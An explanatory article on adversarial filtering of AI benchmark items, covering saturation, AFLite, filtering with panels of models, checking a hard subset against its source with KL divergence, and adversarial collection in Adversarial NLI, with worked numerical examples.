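# Adversarial filtering of benchmark items, and testing whether the hard subset still resembles its source

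## Why benchmark builders keep the items that models get wrong

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Adversarial filtering makes a benchmark harder by running a model over a large collection of tasks and keeping only the ones it gets wrong. The resulting test is shorter and usually spreads strong models' scores further apart. But this selection can change what the test covers, so some builders also measure how much the hard subset differs from the original collection.

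### Items, answer keys and scores

Each task in a benchmark is an item. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, an item is a short story ending in a question, along with an answer key, the number its builders recorded as correct. A grading program gives one point if the model's final answer exactly matches the key, and the accuracy score is the share of items that earn the point. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Some items have no single key. A programming item, for example, may come with tests that the model's code has to pass.

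### Saturation

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items. Model A gets 930 right, model B gets 950, and both get the same 900 easy items right. Those 900 add equally to both scores, so the difference between the models comes entirely from the other 100, where A gets 30 right and B gets 50.

The 2-point gap between A and B could be due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy *s* on *n* items, roughly the amount by which luck in the choice of items moves the score, is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. This is about 0.8 percentage points for A and 0.7 for B, so the gap would need to be about 2.1 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of benchmark papers.

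*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the spread of scores among models released at about the same time falls to zero. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require the top models to be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that maximum, they call this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

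Akhtar and colleagues turned the definition into an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*, then compute $e^{-R^2}$, which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. They found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the index treats benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index uses the square root of the number of items. Take a benchmark of 10,000 items where the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. Treated as 100 items, it has a gap of half a standard error and an index of 0.78. Treated as 10,000, it has a gap of five standard errors and an index of practically zero. In the paper's sensitivity check, switching to the full count barely changed the order of the benchmarks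 (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. So the ordering looks solid, but the claim that nearly half are saturated does not. The finding that larger benchmarks saturate less also comes partly from the formula, which makes the noise smaller as items are added. And because the index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, it does not distinguish five models stuck at 40% from five models at 98%.

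Individual benchmarks give clearer evidence of saturation. When GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, was released in 2018, its builders judged it beyond the methods of the day, but *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) records that it saturated within a year. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, also saturated, with leading models above 90%. Its successor from 2024, MMLU-Pro, has harder questions and ten answer options, and at first it separated models better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, however, the fifteen best models on MMLU-Pro scored above 87% and were within about 4 points of each other. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently,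 dropped the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond from its main index as saturated. Developers have also moved away from MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no MMLU score reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it adds that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing.

A saturated benchmark may also stop predicting performance on other tasks. *BioBench* (2025) compared image models' accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph-classification test, with their performance on ecological tasks such as identifying species. The correlation was 0.82 overall but 0.55 among models above 75% on ImageNet. Some of that drop would appear in any data, because restricting a sample to its top scorers weakens correlations, but it still makes ImageNet accuracy a less reliable guide for choosing between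 two good models.

### Two ways to get hard items

The obvious remedy is to keep only the items that still give models trouble, and builders get them in two ways.

Benchmark builders can filter an existing collection, the source corpus, by running a filtering model on every item and keeping the ones it gets wrong as the hard subset. Many papers call this model the adversary. According to *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), this kind of filtering was first used in language benchmarks for SWAG, a 2018 set of commonsense questions, and its 2019 successor HellaSwag, and the algorithm AFLite turned it into a general procedure for pruning datasets in 2020.

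Benchmark builders can also have people write new items while a model tries to answer them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. This method, called adversarial collection, grew out of experiments in the late 2010s and was developed in the Adversarial NLI dataset (2020) and the Dynabench platform (2021). It became widely known through *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which rejected any question that models at the time could already answer.

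Deleting easy items from a test can widen the gap between two models' scores without adding evidence about which is better. If we delete the 900 items that models A and B both get right, their scores drop from 93% and 95% to 30% and 50%, and a 2-point gap becomes a 20-point gap. B is still ahead by the same 20 items, and an item-by-item comparison uses only the items where the models differ, all of which remain. Filtering with a third model C can lose evidence, because it also removes items that C gets right but on which A and B differ. Filtering helps most when the source corpus is much larger than the test anyone can afford to run. From a corpus of 10,000 items with the same proportions, a builder can pick 1,000 hard ones. Running them costs as much as running the original test, but gives the two models ten times as many chances to differ.

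Benchmark builders can also address saturation without using harder items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) keeps the easy items and has an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts in which models solved them correctly. Using these comparisons to predict each model's ability on harder items produced about a fifth of the error that came from using saturated scores alone. The method failed when judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, change the scoring rule instead. Their five best models get 96% to 98% of some deliberately simple prompts right on a single attempt, but average 85.8% when they have to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and close variants of each prompt. Unlike filtering, both approaches leave the mix of items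 unchanged.

### What a subset can be representative of

The claim that a hard subset is representative is incomplete unless it specifies what the subset represents. The subset can resemble its source corpus in topic mix, spread of difficulty or how it ranks models without resembling the work people actually want done.

A recent benchmark shows how to measure the ones that concern the source. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ChartAct*, wanted a cheap 300-item version of a 1,440-item test on interactive charts. They ran eight inexpensive models on the full test and then searched for the 300 items that minimised a weighted sum of four mismatches:

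- the average difference between each model's accuracy on the subset and on the full set (weight 5.0);
- the average change in the gap between each pair of models (2.0);
- the difference in the spread of difficulty, where an item's difficulty is the number of the eight models that solve it, from none to all (2.0);
- the difference in the mix of chart types (1.2).

The eight models' accuracies on the subset differed from their accuracies on the full set by an average of 0.06 percentage points on one version of the test and 0.13 on the other, and their order did not change. But those same eight models had guided the search for the subset. Huang and colleagues then used the subset to score three more expensive models, and nobody had run those three on the full set to check the results. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 84.5%, far above any of the eight. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which shortens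 tests for computer-using agents, uses a stricter check. It picks the subset using all the agents but one, then tests whether the remaining agent gets the same score on the subset as on the full test.

For some purposes only the ranking matters. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) selects whole datasets from a larger collection so that models keep their order, and one of its measures is the average number of places a model moves in the ranking. A subset can do well by that measure even if every score on it is 30 points too low.

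A subset can match its source in one respect and differ in others. If a source corpus is half chemistry and half law, keeping the 50 hardest items from each half preserves the topic mix but leaves no easy items. Keeping 100 chemistry items with the same spread of difficulty as the whole corpus preserves that spread, but a model that is good at law and weak at chemistry will fall in the ranking. Adversarial filtering changes the spread of difficulty on purpose, and it may or may not preserve the topic mix and the ranking of models.

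Even a subset that matches its source corpus perfectly may not represent real use, because the source may not represent it either. Bean and colleagues point out that any benchmark is a sample from a far larger set of possible items, and that the sampling method affects what the sample is like. Problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, have numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them is a poor guide to success on problems with awkward numbers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps items from 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto the US government's catalogue of occupations. The items cluster in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, gets 1.4% of the items, and law gets 0.3%.

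### Comparing texts with numbers

Checking the topic mix is simple if every item has a topic label. Often the labels are missing or too coarse, so builders use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model assigns to a text. The model has learned from large amounts of text to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. If the lists are treated as coordinates, two questions about acid–base reactions lie close together, and a question about contract law lies far from both.

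*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) used embeddings to compare AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing safety, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The benchmark requests had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the real messages. A cruder method based on word counts gave almost the same figures. According to the paper, the benchmarks do not look like ordinary traffic, but they might still look like real attacks, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

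An average similarity is a blunt summary. To compare a hard subset with its source more finely, a builder can group neighbouring items into topics, count the share of items in each and ask how far the two sets of shares differ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write *p(c)* for the share of topic *c* in the source and *q(c)* for its share in the subset. Then

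$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q(c)\,\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

For each topic, the formula multiplies the new share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, then adds the results across topics. When the new and old shares are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0.

Suppose a source has 1,000 items, 500 in chemistry and 500 in law, and the filtering model gets 200 of the chemistry items and 50 of the law items wrong. The hard subset then has 250 items and is 80% chemistry and 20% law, while the source is 50% each. The KL divergence of the subset's subject mix from the source's is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

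Nats are the units used with natural logarithms, and bits are the units used with base-2 logarithms. Dividing nats by ln 2, about 0.693, gives bits, so 0.19 nats is 0.28 bits. In bits, the figure is the average number of extra binary digits per item needed to record the topics of the 80/20 subset using a code designed for the 50/50 source. The best code for the source uses one digit per item, while a code designed for the subset could average 0.72. In nats, the figure is the average amount that each item drawn at random from the subset adds to the log odds that the items came from an 80/20 collection rather than a 50/50 one. After ten items, the odds have typically shifted by a factor of about seven.

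KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them gives a KL(*p* ‖ *q*) of 0.22 nats for the same pair. If the filter had removed every law item, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) would be infinite, but KL(*q* ‖ *p*) would stay finite because a subset cannot contain a topic that its source lacks. Papers that report a KL figure without the direction and the unit are hard to compare.

A low divergence shows only that the subset matches its source on the property used to compute the shares. A subset made of the 50 hardest chemistry items and the 50 hardest law items has zero topic divergence from its source, yet a model that gets 90% of the source right might get only 20% of the subset right. A reader who sees only the 20% has little basis for estimating how the model would do on the source.

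## Filtering an existing corpus with a model

The first adversarial filters dropped no items. They kept the questions and replaced the wrong answer options with harder ones.

### From harder wrong answers to fewer items

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a multiple-choice test of common sense about everyday scenes. Each item gives a caption from a video and the first words of the next caption, and the model has to pick the real continuation from four endings. The wrong endings are the difficult part of building such a test, because people who write them by the thousand fall into habits of length and wording. A model can learn these patterns, which researchers call annotation artefacts, and score well without understanding the scene.

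Zellers and colleagues had a small language model write 1,023 endings for each caption, then searched that pool for endings whose style didn't reveal that they were generated. In each round, they trained four simple models on a random 80% of the items to tell real endings from generated ones by surface features such as length and common words. In the other 20%, the procedure could replace any generated ending that the models rated below the real one with an ending from the pool that they rated higher. It replaced two endings per item, then repeated the process with a new random split. Over many rounds, the models' accuracy fell from about 60% to almost chance. Crowd workers then removed endings that were gibberish or that suited the caption better than the real one. People scored 88% on the finished test of 113,000 items, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

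BERT, a language model that Google released later in 2018, soon reached 86% accuracy on the test. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how. When they showed BERT only the four endings, without the caption, its accuracy fell by just 12 points. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%, against 25% for guessing. The generated endings evidently still differed in style from the real ones, in ways that the four simple models were too weak to detect.

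They ran the filtering again with BERT-Large as the filtering model. On endings from SWAG's generator, BERT's accuracy settled near 75% however many endings the procedure swapped, because the filter could only select from the existing pool, which held no harder ones. On endings written by OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings, both for video captions and for passages from the how-to site WikiHow. This time the filter initially made the caption items too hard for people, who picked the real ending only 60% of the time because many of the surviving "wrong" endings were plausible. Several rounds of replacing those endings raised human accuracy to 94%, and BERT's score rose too. On the finished test of 70,000 items, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. In 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, so models now score about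 as well as people on HellaSwag, as they did on its predecessor.

*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) drops items instead of swapping options. Its questions follow the Winograd schema, in which the solver has to say what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large". Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in near-identical pairs, where changing one word flips the answer, and 53,000 of them passed a check by other workers. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 6,000 of these, discarded them, and used the model once to compute embeddings of the other 47,000.

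All later steps ran on the stored embeddings with linear classifiers, which take little compute. This method, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), never retrains a large model. It also needs no pool of generated text, so a model cannot learn to recognise the generator's style. It kept 12,282 items.

### What AFLite tries to minimise

A year later Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, spelled out the objective that AFLite approximates. Take a subset *S* of the dataset *D*. Set aside some of its items at random as a held-out set *T*, train a simple classifier on the embeddings and answers of the rest, and measure its accuracy on *T*. The average of that accuracy over all the ways of choosing *T* is

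$$\mathcal{R}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\text{accuracy on } T \text{ of a classifier trained on } S\setminus T\big]$$

If this number is high, the answers to some items give away the answers to others. The ideal filter would return

$$S^{*}=\underset{S\subset D,\ |S|\ge n}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{R}(S)$$

The filter searches for the subset of at least *n* items where the classifiers do worst on items they have not seen. Without this minimum, the search could end with only a few unusual items.

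Computing this directly is infeasible for a dataset of useful size. With 20 items and *n* = 10, there are already 616,666 subsets to compare. The expectation for each subset averages over possible held-out sets, and each of these requires training a classifier. The number of held-out sets also grows exponentially.

Le Bras and colleagues get around the second problem by regrouping the sum. Accuracy on *T* is an average over the items in *T*. So if every held-out set has the same size and the same probability, the average over splits equals an average over items:

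$$\mathcal{R}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p(i)$$

Here *p(i)*, the predictability score, is the probability that a classifier trained without item *i* predicts its answer correctly. Estimating it takes only a modest number of random splits, and the items with the highest scores contribute most to the total.

The first problem, the number of subsets, remains, and AFLite handles it greedily. It deletes the most predictable items, re-estimates the scores and repeats. This is only an approximation, because each deletion changes the training data for the remaining items and therefore their scores. AFLite does not look ahead to those changes, and it never puts an item back.

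### The procedure, and one round by hand

1. Train a large model once on a small sample, discard the sample, and compute an embedding of every remaining item.
2. Pick *t* items at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings and answers, and let it predict the answers of all the others. Do this *m* times, with a new random split each time.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
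4. Delete the *k* items with the highest scores, but none with a score below the threshold *τ*.
5. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when only *n* items remain or when fewer than *k* items reach *τ*.

For WinoGrande the settings were *m* = 64, *t* = 10,000, *k* = 500 and *τ* = 0.75.

Suppose we have six yes/no questions, and the embedding of each is a single number, its length in words. Short questions in this set tend to have the answer yes because of how people happened to write them. Let *m* = 3, *t* = 2, *k* = 3, *τ* = 0.75 and *n* = 3. Each classifier trains on one yes question and one no question and puts a cut-off halfway between their lengths. In all three splits the yes question is shorter, so the classifier predicts yes below the cut-off and no above it.

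| Item | Words | Answer | Split 1 (cut-off 14) | Split 2 (cut-off 11) | Split 3 (cut-off 27) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | yes | training | right | right | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9 | yes | right | training | right | 1.0 |
| 3 | 24 | yes | wrong | wrong | training | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | no | training | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 5 | 30 | no | right | right | training | 1.0 |
| 6 | 13 | no | wrong | training | wrong | 0 |

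In split 1, the classifier trains on items 1 and 4, so its cut-off is (8 + 20)/2 = 14. It correctly predicts yes for item 2, which has 9 words, and incorrectly predicts no for item 3, which has 24. After three splits, every item has two predictions. The average score, 58%, is the estimate of *R* for the six items.

Items 1, 2 and 5 score above the threshold, so AFLite deletes them. The one remaining yes question has 24 words, and the two remaining no questions have 20 and 13. Length still predicts the answer, but in the opposite direction. Deleting every item that fits a shortcut leaves the ones that break it, and a model trained on those could learn the reverse rule. In a real dataset, *k* is a small share of the items, so a single round cannot overshoot this far. The next round also trains new classifiers on the remaining items, and they would learn a reversed shortcut too. AFLite stops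 deleting once too few items meet the threshold of being predictable at least 75% of the time, so mild shortcuts remain.

Sakaguchi and colleagues used KL divergence to see what AFLite had removed from WinoGrande. They reduced each embedding to its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then compared the distribution of positions for items whose answer is the first option with the distribution for items whose answer is the second. They did not use KL divergence to compare the subset with its source. The divergence between the two groups was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 after AFLite. Deleting the same number of items at random left it at 2.51, and a filter based on the association of single words with answers brought it to 2.42.

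Some of the items the filter deleted from WinoGrande could be answered by matching sentiment. In one, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Loves" and "exciting" are both positive, so a model can link "them" to the balls without understanding the sentence. The items were written in pairs, but the filter evaluated each sentence separately and often deleted only one of the two, leaving about a third of the surviving items without a partner. People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model of 2019 scored 79.1% after training on all the available data.

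### Tests on planted shortcuts, sentences and photographs

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data with a shortcut they had planted. They placed points in concentric circles and labelled each point by its circle, so no straight line separates the two classes. Then they added extra features to every point, which gave away the class for 75% of the points in each class and were noise for the rest. With these features, a linear classifier was between 74% and 84% accurate, depending on how far apart the circles were. After AFLite filtered the data, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 51% and 53%, barely above chance.

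A classifier that can draw curved boundaries, and so can learn the circles, scored 84% to 97% before filtering and 71% to 91% afterwards. AFLite had removed the shortcut and left a solvable task, as intended. But this classifier also lost 6 to 13 points, with the largest drop where the circles were closest together.

AFLite was also tested on real data from SNLI, a dataset of 550,000 training sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With RoBERTa's embeddings and a strict setting, AFLite cut the training set to 92,000 items, and RoBERTa's accuracy on data filtered in the same way fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Less training data explains only a small part of that drop, since RoBERTa still reached 88.3% when trained on a random 92,000 items. Repeated filtering also mattered, since deleting the same number of items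 in one pass with one model lowered accuracy only to 72.1%.

The human score fell as well, from 88.1% to 77.8%. RoBERTa scored 4.5 points above people on the original set and 15.2 points below them on the filtered one, so the filter lowered the model's score far more. But the human score is based on the labels that five annotators gave each pair when SNLI was built, so its drop means that those annotators agreed less often on the pairs that survived. The filtered set also has a much higher ratio of neutral pairs to contradictions. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may delete items that are easy for good reasons.

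If the deleted items teach shortcuts, a model trained without them should do better on tests from other sources. To check this, they compared training on 182,000 SNLI items kept by a looser filter setting with training on the full 550,000 and on a random 182,000. The clearest gains came on HANS, a test that catches models which judge whether one sentence implies another by the words they share. Accuracy on its three parts rose from 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% with the full data to 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% with the filtered data, though the last figure varied a lot between runs. With the random subset, all three figures were lower than with the full data. On two other collections of diagnostic tests, filtered and full training were within three points of each other in every category, with neither consistently ahead. On Adversarial NLI, after further training on that dataset's own items, the model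 first trained on the filtered data led by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points in the three rounds.

The results on photographs are less favourable. AFLite cut ImageNet to 40% of its size, and the accuracy of a strong image model, EfficientNet-B7, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to be difficult, the model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered 40%, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet. Training on the filtered items therefore helped more than training on the same number of random ones, but removing the other 60% still lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A.

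These experiments filter training and test data together, so they provide more evidence about training sets than about the scores of a model that has never been exposed to the benchmark. Phang and colleagues later adapted AFLite to filter a test set alone.

### Rules for models that need no training

A large language model can answer a benchmark item without being trained on the rest of the benchmark. The builder therefore doesn't need to train classifiers or repeat rounds of filtering, and only needs a rule for deciding which wrong answers make an item hard. This kind of filter deletes an item because the model can answer it, whether by a shortcut, from memory or by working it out, while AFLite deletes an item because classifiers trained on other items in the dataset can predict its answer.

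The simplest filter keeps the questions that one model gets wrong. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test about describing data that change over time, has 38,400 questions, including a hard subset of 7,000 that Qwen 2.5 Omni got wrong. Five other models scored 5 to 29 points lower on the hard subset than on a sample of the questions Qwen had answered correctly.

A model may miss an item once through bad luck, so many builders keep only the items it misses on all *k* attempts. If a model solves an item with probability *s* on each attempt, the item survives with probability $(1-s)^k$. With 16 attempts, an item that the model solves half the time has almost no chance of surviving, but one that it solves one time in ten still survives 18.5% of the time. *Projected Distillation* (2026) uses this rule with 16 attempts to pick training problems. Only 1.63% of the GSM8K training pool is hard enough for Qwen3-8B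 to be selected. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the same rule selects 1,991 problems for Qwen3-8B and 4,046 for OLMo-2-7B, so the hard subset depends on the model.

*PhysUniBench* (2025), a physics test with images, makes further use of the same kind of data. The vision model Qwen2.5-VL-72B attempted every problem 16 times. The builders dropped the problems it solved every time and graded the rest by difficulty. When it failed all 16 times, they turned the problem into a multiple-choice item and drew the wrong options from the model's incorrect answers. This resembles SWAG's approach, except that the model used for filtering also supplies the wrong options.

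Selecting items that a model repeatedly fails only helps if the model fails at the task that the benchmark scores. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether models can find errors that its builders planted in medical reasoning. For its hard subset of 700 items out of 6,500, GPT-4o-mini had to get the original medical question wrong in all eight attempts, and the planted error had to be mild and leave the final answer unchanged. Nine much stronger models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test. This may be partly because GPT-4o-mini is weak, but the filter also tested answering questions, which is a different skill from spotting a bad step in someone else's answer.

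### Panels of filtering models

Filtering with a panel of models makes the choice of items depend less on any one model's blind spots. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) began by running eight small open models over MMLU and dropping the 5,886 items that more than four of them got right. The panel was less varied than its size suggests, because four of the eight were versions of Meta's Llama 2. Any item that all four got wrong stayed in, since at most four models could have answered it correctly.

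After filtering, MMLU-Pro added science and mathematics problems from three other sources, used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the answer options from four to ten by writing more wrong ones, and had experts review the result. The experts found 350 wrong answer keys among the MMLU items and 1,953 supposedly wrong options that were correct. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro. The filter and the later changes all contribute to this gap, and the published scores do not show how much of it comes from the filter.

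A panel's results can also guide human reviewers. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), in *ARCH-B*, generated 2,200 questions that ask a model to recognise the same building in photographs and drawings. They kept the 1,013 that at most two of four models got right. They were wary of the 147 that all four models missed, since such items may be hard, ambiguous or broken. Two researchers then reviewed the whole pool and passed 354 questions. *LIME* (2024), which prunes tests that combine images and text, removes items that at least six of ten models solve. Similarly, it has GPT-4V and then people check for errors in the items that no model solves.

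Questions selected as hard for a panel of models are not necessarily hard for every model on it. Of the 1,013 questions in ARCH-B's pool, 610 had been solved by half the panel. GPT-4.1, one of the four models on the panel, scored 78.0% on the final test.

The loosest rule keeps an item if at least one model gets it wrong. Under this rule, adding a model can only enlarge the hard subset, the opposite of what happens when every model must fail. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies the loose rule to seven AI judges, models that compare two answers and pick the better one. At least one judge erred on 245 of 2,092 items. The paper acknowledges that the result is circular, because it then measures the same judges on items chosen for their errors. So it adds 139 items for which a model gave the good answer a small flaw and surrounded the bad answer's central error with true statements.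 Invented facts are the central error in 62% of the filtered items and 28% of the constructed ones.

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, uses the loose rule on a mixed corpus of 2,664 items from six benchmarks, and keeps the 1,253 that at least one of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic got wrong. The six benchmarks fared very differently:

| Benchmark | Subject | Items in source | Items kept | Failure rate |
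|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | science questions | 500 | 39 | 7.8% |
| HumanEval | programming | 164 | 29 | 17.7% |
| IFEval | following instructions | 500 | 106 | 21.2% |
| GSM8K | arithmetic | 500 | 133 | 26.6% |
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 500 | 455 | 91.0% |
| MBPP | programming | 500 | 491 | 98.2% |

MMLU and MBPP make up 38% of the source and 75% of the hard subset. The subset's benchmark mix has a KL divergence of 0.32 nats from the source's, well above the 0.19 in the chemistry and law example.

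Those items are probably not hard. All four models failed 356 of the 500 MMLU items, yet leading models score above 90% on MMLU elsewhere. All four also failed 453 of the 500 MBPP problems while doing well on HumanEval, which tests a similar skill. A fault in the prompts or grading would explain these failures better than difficulty. These two benchmarks supply 809 of the 836 items that every model failed, which is almost two thirds of the hard subset. A filter that uses only pass/fail results cannot distinguish a hard item from a broken grader, so builders should check the pipeline when the failure rate on a familiar benchmark is near 100%.

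### Removing leaked and near-duplicate items as well

Some builders use the filtering step to clean the corpus too. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) applies three separate criteria, each of which marks items for deletion:

- An item is easy if all seven models on a panel of leading open models answer it correctly with a confidence above 0.8. A random 10% of the easy items stay in, so that the result is not entirely hard.
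- An item counts as contaminated, meaning that models probably saw it in training, if all seven pick the right option with the same confidence when they see only the options and no question.
- Items are near-duplicates if their embeddings lie closer together than a threshold set separately for each dataset. The method groups such items and deletes a random half of each group.

The second criterion may also catch items whose options are badly written. A model can pick the right option without seeing the question because it has memorised the item, or because the wrong options look wrong. Both are reasons to drop the item, but only memorisation is contamination.

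The filter removed an average of 48% of the items from three multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC, a set of school science questions, shrank from 3,530 items to 1,097, MMLU from 14,042 to 8,000, and CommonsenseQA from 1,221 to 802. Scores fell by several points or more, and the best model, Qwen2-72B, went from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU.

Model rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Across 29 models, it was 0.951 for ARC, 0.978 for MMLU and 0.965 for CommonsenseQA. There are 406 pairs of models, so ARC's 0.951 means that about ten pairs changed order. The method partly explains this stability, since deleting items that all seven panel models get right cannot reorder those seven. It can reorder the other 22, and deleting contaminated and near-duplicate items can reorder any of the 29.

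Another check compared model accuracy with human preferences, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. On ARC, the correlation between accuracy and Arena rating rose from 0.783 to 0.845 after filtering. It rose from 0.764 to 0.776 on MMLU and fell from 0.666 to 0.660 on CommonsenseQA. With only 29 models, the last two changes are too small to mean anything, so only the ARC result supports the claim that filtering brings a benchmark closer to human judgement.

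Filtering made MMLU more mathematical but kept models in nearly the same order. It removed 73% of the items on high-school government and politics and 67% of those on high-school psychology, but only 4% of those on abstract algebra and 5% of those on high-school physics. If the source has many wrong answer keys, the share of items with wrong keys may also be larger in the filtered set.

### Adding human review

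*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems in which a model must apply written rules to a case. The problems cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. To find the hard ones, the researchers ran OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice each on every problem. The models had to translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a program then worked out the answer. A problem was marked as potentially hard if at least one of the six runs failed. People then reviewed the marked problems in several passes and removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. Some of the remaining problems became the hard set, and the rest went back into the training data so that it would not consist only of easy problems.

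The hard set has 251 problems, 4% of the source. Housing law accounts for 85% of the source but only 31% of the hard set. The hard housing problems also have much shorter legal texts, averaging 588 tokens against 2,219 for all housing problems in the source. The human review improved the quality of the items, but it did not preserve the source's proportions and was not designed to.

The small size limits what the scores can show. In the main comparison, o3 had the best score on the 35 tax calculations, 44.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 60%. Difficulty also depended on the prompt. On the 80 hard airline problems, o3 scored 18.5% when it had to write the Prolog program without examples, and 90.8% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

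## Having people write items that a model gets wrong

A filter can only choose among items that already exist, as Zellers and colleagues found when SWAG's pool of endings ran out of hard ones. Adversarial collection removes that limit because a writer whose item the model gets right can reword it or try a different approach.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected new items in three rounds for natural language inference (NLI), the task in SNLI, with its three labels of implication, contradiction or neither. A round went like this:

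1. A crowd worker gets a short passage and a target label, and writes a sentence, the hypothesis, that deserves that label.
2. The model predicts a label, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each of the three.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again with the same passage and label, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If the model is wrong, the worker explains what probably misled it.
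4. Two other workers check each item that fooled the model, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Items still in dispute drop out.
5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new items and older data, and start the next round with that model and fresh passages.

One passage from the second round said that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, and the worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted that the passage implied this. The first two checkers disagreed, and the third agreed with the writer.

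| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering model | BERT-Large | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models, trained on more data |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Mean tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Filtering model's score on the round's test | 0.0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |

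The verified error rate is the share of collected items that the model got wrong and that the checkers confirmed. The raw error rates were higher because the checkers did not confirm all the apparent errors. The verified rate rose slightly in round 3 because that round added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles, while the first two used only Wikipedia passages. On the Wikipedia passages alone, the verified rate fell again, to 6.9%, and workers needed 7.4 tries on average.

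The test sets contain only confirmed errors, with about equal numbers of each label. The training sets also include items the model labeled correctly, which are the majority. Some workers' items appear only in the test sets, so a model cannot score higher on them by learning those workers' phrasing habits.

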